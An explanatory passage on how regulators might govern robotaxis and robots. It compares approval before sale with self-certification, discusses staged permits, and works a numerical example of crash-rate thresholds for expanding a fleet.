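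The best argument for approval before sale is that bystanders haven't agreed to take part in an experiment. A recall usually comes after a fault has put people in danger, and a software fault can be in every car in a fleet. Recalls can also fail to solve the problem, as Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones did. A maker that needs approval has a strong reason to show its evidence to someone outside the company.

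Supporters of self-certification can answer that the most important evidence doesn't exist before launch. No authority can tell from documents whether a fleet will kill fewer people than human drivers over billions of miles. If the cars are safer, keeping them off the road leads to more deaths. Software also changes often, and requiring approval for every version would delay fixes as well as new features. Approval doesn't guarantee a good check either. American regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own staff, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

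Self-certification works best when there is a clear standard and a failure does little harm. A light delivery robot that moves slowly and stops on contact may be a good candidate. The American rules for robotaxis are harder to defend, because a maker can certify the brakes without certifying that the car will apply them when it should. Review by an authority matters more for a humanoid robot that lifts patients than for either of these, because the humanoid has no long record and a recall wouldn't help a patient already injured in a fall.

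### Permission in stages

A regulator can also let a company start small and expand as evidence accumulates. California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and offering a service to the public. Federal exemptions from equipment standards limit how many vehicles a maker can put into use and for how long. Zoox, whose robotaxis have no manual controls, applied for an exemption in September 2025, and Covington reported in mid-2026 that the company was still waiting for a decision.

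Suppose a regulator lets a new company run 100 robotaxis for a year, and each drives 50,000 miles. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were in 1.49 non-fatal injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, we would expect the fleet to have about seven such crashes in its 5 million miles. The regulator announces beforehand that the fleet can expand only if it has at most two. Cars only as safe as human drivers would then have about a 2% chance of qualifying, while cars five times as safe would have about an 81% chance. This assumes that the company's streets are as dangerous as those in the comparison and that it reports every injury.

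The regulator would learn almost nothing about deaths from the trial. Human drivers average only about 0.1 fatal crashes in 5 million miles, so a fleet several times as deadly would probably have none. The regulator would still need a safety case and tests of rare dangers, and would have to check that a major software update hadn't made the first year's record irrelevant.

Stages also protect people only if the regulator is willing to move a company back to an earlier one. That gets harder as more passengers and workers depend on the service. Announcing the limits in advance helps, because the company can't then argue that a crash that exceeds them was a special case. The regulator can also withdraw part of a permission, as California did with Waymo's freeway driving.
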